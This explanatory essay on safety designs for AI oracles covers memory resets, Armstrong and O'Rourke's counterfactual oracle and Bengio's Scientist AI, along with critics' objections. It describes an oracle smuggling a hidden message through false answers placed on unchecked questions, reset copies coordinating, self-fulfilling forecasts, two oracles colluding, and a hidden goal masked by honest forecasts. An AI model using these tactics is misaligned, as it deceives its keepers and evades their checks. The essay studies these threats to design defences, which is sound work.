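The philosopher Toby Ord suggested restoring an oracle to its original state after each answer, an idea that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in 2012. The reset would erase the oracle's memory of the questions it had answered and anything it had learned about the people who asked them.

Resetting the oracle after each answer disrupts plans that depend on building trust over time. An oracle with a memory might give 50 good answers about batteries and exploit its keepers' trust on the 51st. With resets, the copy that receives the 51st question doesn't know whether any came before it. If each copy cares only about its own answer, the earlier copies also have no reason to earn trust that only a later copy could use.

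If the copies care about the outside world, one copy can benefit from trust that another has earned. They don't need a shared memory, because identical systems facing similar questions can work out the same plan, as the critics of Christiano's genies pointed out. Some plans don't need coordination at all. Suppose the science agency puts each of its 40 projects to a fresh copy. If every copy prefers a world without tests for hidden goals, each will reject any project to develop them, with or without resets. Keepers can also undo a reset by accident, because a new copy can learn a good deal about the previous one from a question that begins "Now that your alloy has passed its tests".

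Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considered whether an oracle could smuggle out a dangerous message if it can only answer "yes" or "no" and its keepers reset it each time. He concluded that this may be possible in principle, but that its feasibility in practice is unclear and depends on how well the oracle can hide its dishonest answers.

An example shows why it matters to hide from the system which questions its keepers cannot check. Suppose copies of the system want to spell out a 100-bit message in the log of answers. Each could use some feature of its question, such as the number of letters, to decide which bit of the message to send. About half the bits would match the true answers by chance, so the message would require about 50 false answers. If the keepers checked a random tenth of all answers, the chance of missing every false one would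 be 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. But if the system knew which questions the keepers could not check, it could lie only on those.

### A reward for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle changes what the system gains from an answer. They start from a design that is safe but useless, in which the keepers always shut the oracle down before they read what it wrote. The oracle can't gain anything by manipulating them, but it can't gain anything by being right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by rewarding a few answers that nobody reads:

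1. The keepers ask for a prediction of some quantity F, such as the price of a tonne of copper in three months, and the oracle answers with a number, o.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so rarely, perhaps one time in a hundred.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read what it wrote.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price in a source chosen beforehand and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

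The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where E is the event that the answer is hidden, I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the score for accuracy. One suitable score is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is then

E[R] = −P(E) · ( Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)² )

The keepers fix P(E), the chance of hiding the answer. The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable the price is when nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle's answer can't change it. The oracle can affect only the final squared term, which is smallest when o equals E[F | E], the expected price given that the answer stays hidden. If copper is equally likely to cost $8,000 or $10,000 in that case, the best answer is $9,000.

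The oracle's reward is always zero when people read its answer, so it can't get any reward by persuading someone to release it. It has to answer before it learns whether anyone will read the answer, so even the answers its keepers read are written for the automatic scorer.

The design doesn't limit how much the oracle may write. Keepers can ask for a thousand forecasts at once and add up the scores. If each forecast has three digits, the answer carries about 10,000 bits. That is far too many for a limit on bits to offer any protection, so safety depends entirely on the reward.

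The oracle can also choose what to forecast. Suppose it has to name the most likely winner of an election and give a probability, o. It scores 2o − o² if that candidate wins and −o² if not. If it names a candidate with a 60 per cent chance and gives that figure honestly, it scores 0.36 on average. With a 30 per cent candidate, it would average only 0.09, so the oracle does best by naming the favourite.

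### Predictions that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction stayed hidden, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. When the public could see the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

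The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions didn't, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast. By the experiment's formula, even a perfect predictor of those profits would have an average squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

For the company that would have earned 6, a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to give that figure, and publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent.

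For some questions, more than one prediction would come true if published. If a trusted oracle forecasts a fuel shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one. If it forecasts normal supplies, they may buy as usual and the fuel will last. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts scores well either way, so it can determine whether there is a shortage by choosing which forecast to give. A counterfactual oracle has to predict what drivers would do if they saw no forecast.

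The experiment shows that this reward produces the intended kind of forecast. It doesn't test whether the reward would restrain a system capable of manipulating people, because a network with a single layer of 128 artificial neurons can't plan to do that.

Whether the gap between unread and published predictions matters depends on why people want the forecast. An investor wants to know what a company will earn after everyone has read the prediction, but a town that asks how many people will drown in next month's flood wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. If the oracle predicts 500 deaths and the town evacuates in time because of it, the forecast will have been useful even though fewer people die than it predicted.

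### The price of keeping some answers hidden

The keepers must be able to score a hidden answer, which rules out many requests. A prediction of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if they actually test the treatment whenever the prediction is hidden. This can still take far less work than testing every treatment. With 1,000 treatments and a one in a hundred chance of hiding each prediction, they would run about ten trials and could read the other 990 predictions. But to learn about damage to fertility after ten years, they would have to run those trials for ten years and measure fertility.

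Asking for a new drug design is even harder. A laboratory would have to make and test the design to score it, so an answer that was supposed to stay unread would still affect the world. The counterfactual oracle is therefore mainly useful for forecasting. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, which is easier to arrange for a program that compares two numbers than for one that judges an essay.

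Armstrong and O'Rourke tell keepers not to repeat a question after losing the answer. If the keepers lost the copper forecast and put the same question to a second oracle, they would probably read its answer and trade on it. The first oracle could foresee this and predict a price that the second had influenced. For its forecast to be free of either oracle's influence, the first would have to assume that both answers stayed hidden, which happens only once in 10,000 times if the draws are independent.

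The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it gets feedback on one question in a hundred. Hiding answers more often would speed up its training but leave its keepers with fewer forecasts to read.

The most serious difficulty is that the system's goal may differ from the reward the keepers give, which is all the formula describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a system that maximises this reward. If training instead produced one whose goal was more paperclips, it could use the 99 per cent of answers that people read to pursue that goal, even if that meant a poor score on the rest. Good scores on hidden answers wouldn't rule this out, because such a system might forecast honestly until it received a question where lying would lead to more paperclips.

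### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, leads the main current attempt to avoid giving the system such wants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposal "Scientist AI". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025, with $40 million in donations, to develop a safer kind of system than today's leading models. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people amounts to training it to care about the consequences of its outputs, which can give it goals that nobody intended.

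Scientist AI would learn to explain a fixed collection of data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. A model trained in the ordinary way on a web page that calls a drug safe learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI's data would instead record only that a particular author made the claim on a particular date. Whether the drug is safe would be a separate, unobserved fact, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability from all relevant evidence, including other studies and the author's reasons for making the claim. Users could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what a person would say about it.

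Training would never reward the predictor for what happened after someone used its answer. Developers could record those events and add them to the data for a later predictor, but they couldn't use them to choose between versions of the current one. The predictor would also keep no memory between questions, much as in Ord's proposal.

The two papers handle self-fulfilling predictions differently. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system's output had no effect, for example because somebody immediately deleted it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can fail if the imagined situation contradicts the data. The situation then has probability zero, so any probability that assumes it is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. Because the system could then choose its answer freely, they propose rejecting questions that contradict the data.

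The 2026 paper instead looks for a prediction that will still be right after people have seen it. In symbols, the published probability q must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate that y is true given the context x, and "do" means that the estimate takes into account the effects of publishing q. The same condition applied to the company's profit gives 10.5. For the fuel shortage, at least two forecasts satisfy it. The predictor doesn't choose between them. A separate program does so by a rule that people have written and inspected, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

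This is an improvement because it gives the keepers a choice that an ordinary oracle would make for itself. But the program relies on the predictor's estimates of harm to choose between forecasts and to withhold answers that seem too dangerous. A predictor could still influence the outcome by underestimating particular risks.

### How rare dangerous predictors might be

Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. Their main theorem says that, at any stage of training,

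P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their estimates are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

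The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends heavily on it. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it underestimate every risk of this kind. The share that makes all 10,000 errors is then at least one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. A hidden goal would be a flaw of this kind. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would still need a rare pattern of errors, and that training doesn't directly push it towards that pattern. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

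The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it is much less reassuring for the air force that asks one question about a radar signal.

They also offer a mathematical test for whether a predictor favours particular outcomes. If two futures were equally likely before training and fit the past equally well, swapping them throughout a question should leave the predictor's answer unchanged. For example, a number might start at zero and move up or down by one at each step, with published predictions affecting the odds. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The test therefore doesn't protect against a harmful outcome that has no equally likely counterpart.

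Bengio and colleagues specify what their data processing must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A reader commenting on the online announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player when somebody makes the moves it rates highest. The paper acknowledges that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and their results back into it.

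The reader also objected that several complete accounts of the world might fit the data, each giving consistent answers to every question, and that people couldn't tell if a superintelligent system was choosing among them. Bengio replies that the system should average over the possible theories. If two equally probable theories put the risk from a drug at zero and 40 per cent, the predictor should report 20 per cent, so it doesn't get to choose between them. This works if the average is calculated exactly, but a real predictor would have to approximate it, and its users couldn't check most of the averages.

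A third objection was that counterfactual questions fail if systems collude. Suppose one oracle forecasts wheat prices and another forecasts shipping rates, and each earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden. The wheat oracle could distort its forecast so that people who read it act in ways that make shipping rates easier to predict. The shipping oracle could do the same for wheat prices. Both would earn more if each gained more reward from the other's help than it lost by making its own forecast less accurate. The reward removes an oracle's reason to influence people for its own direct benefit, but not its reason to help another oracle in return for similar help.

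A participant in the same discussion defended the general approach without claiming that it was guaranteed to work. They argued that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system frequent feedback. Training a system to raise a company's share price over several years is near the high-risk end, and scoring a system only on its outputs is near the low-risk end. This seems a better case for Scientist AI than a strict division between agents and predictors, because it requires only that some kinds of training carry less risk than others.

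*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the problem that even a predictor with no goals, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an AI agent to find the cure. Karnofsky and Tallinn's distinction between predictions and plans applies here too.

The same critic doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting on the world, since two things can occur together for many reasons. The 2025 paper offers a partial answer: the system proposes informative experiments, people carry them out, and the results go into the next dataset. People would have to judge whether each experiment was safe, and Bengio and colleagues suggest screening the experiments with a second copy of the predictor. The critic expects laboratories that let their systems explore freely to stay ahead.
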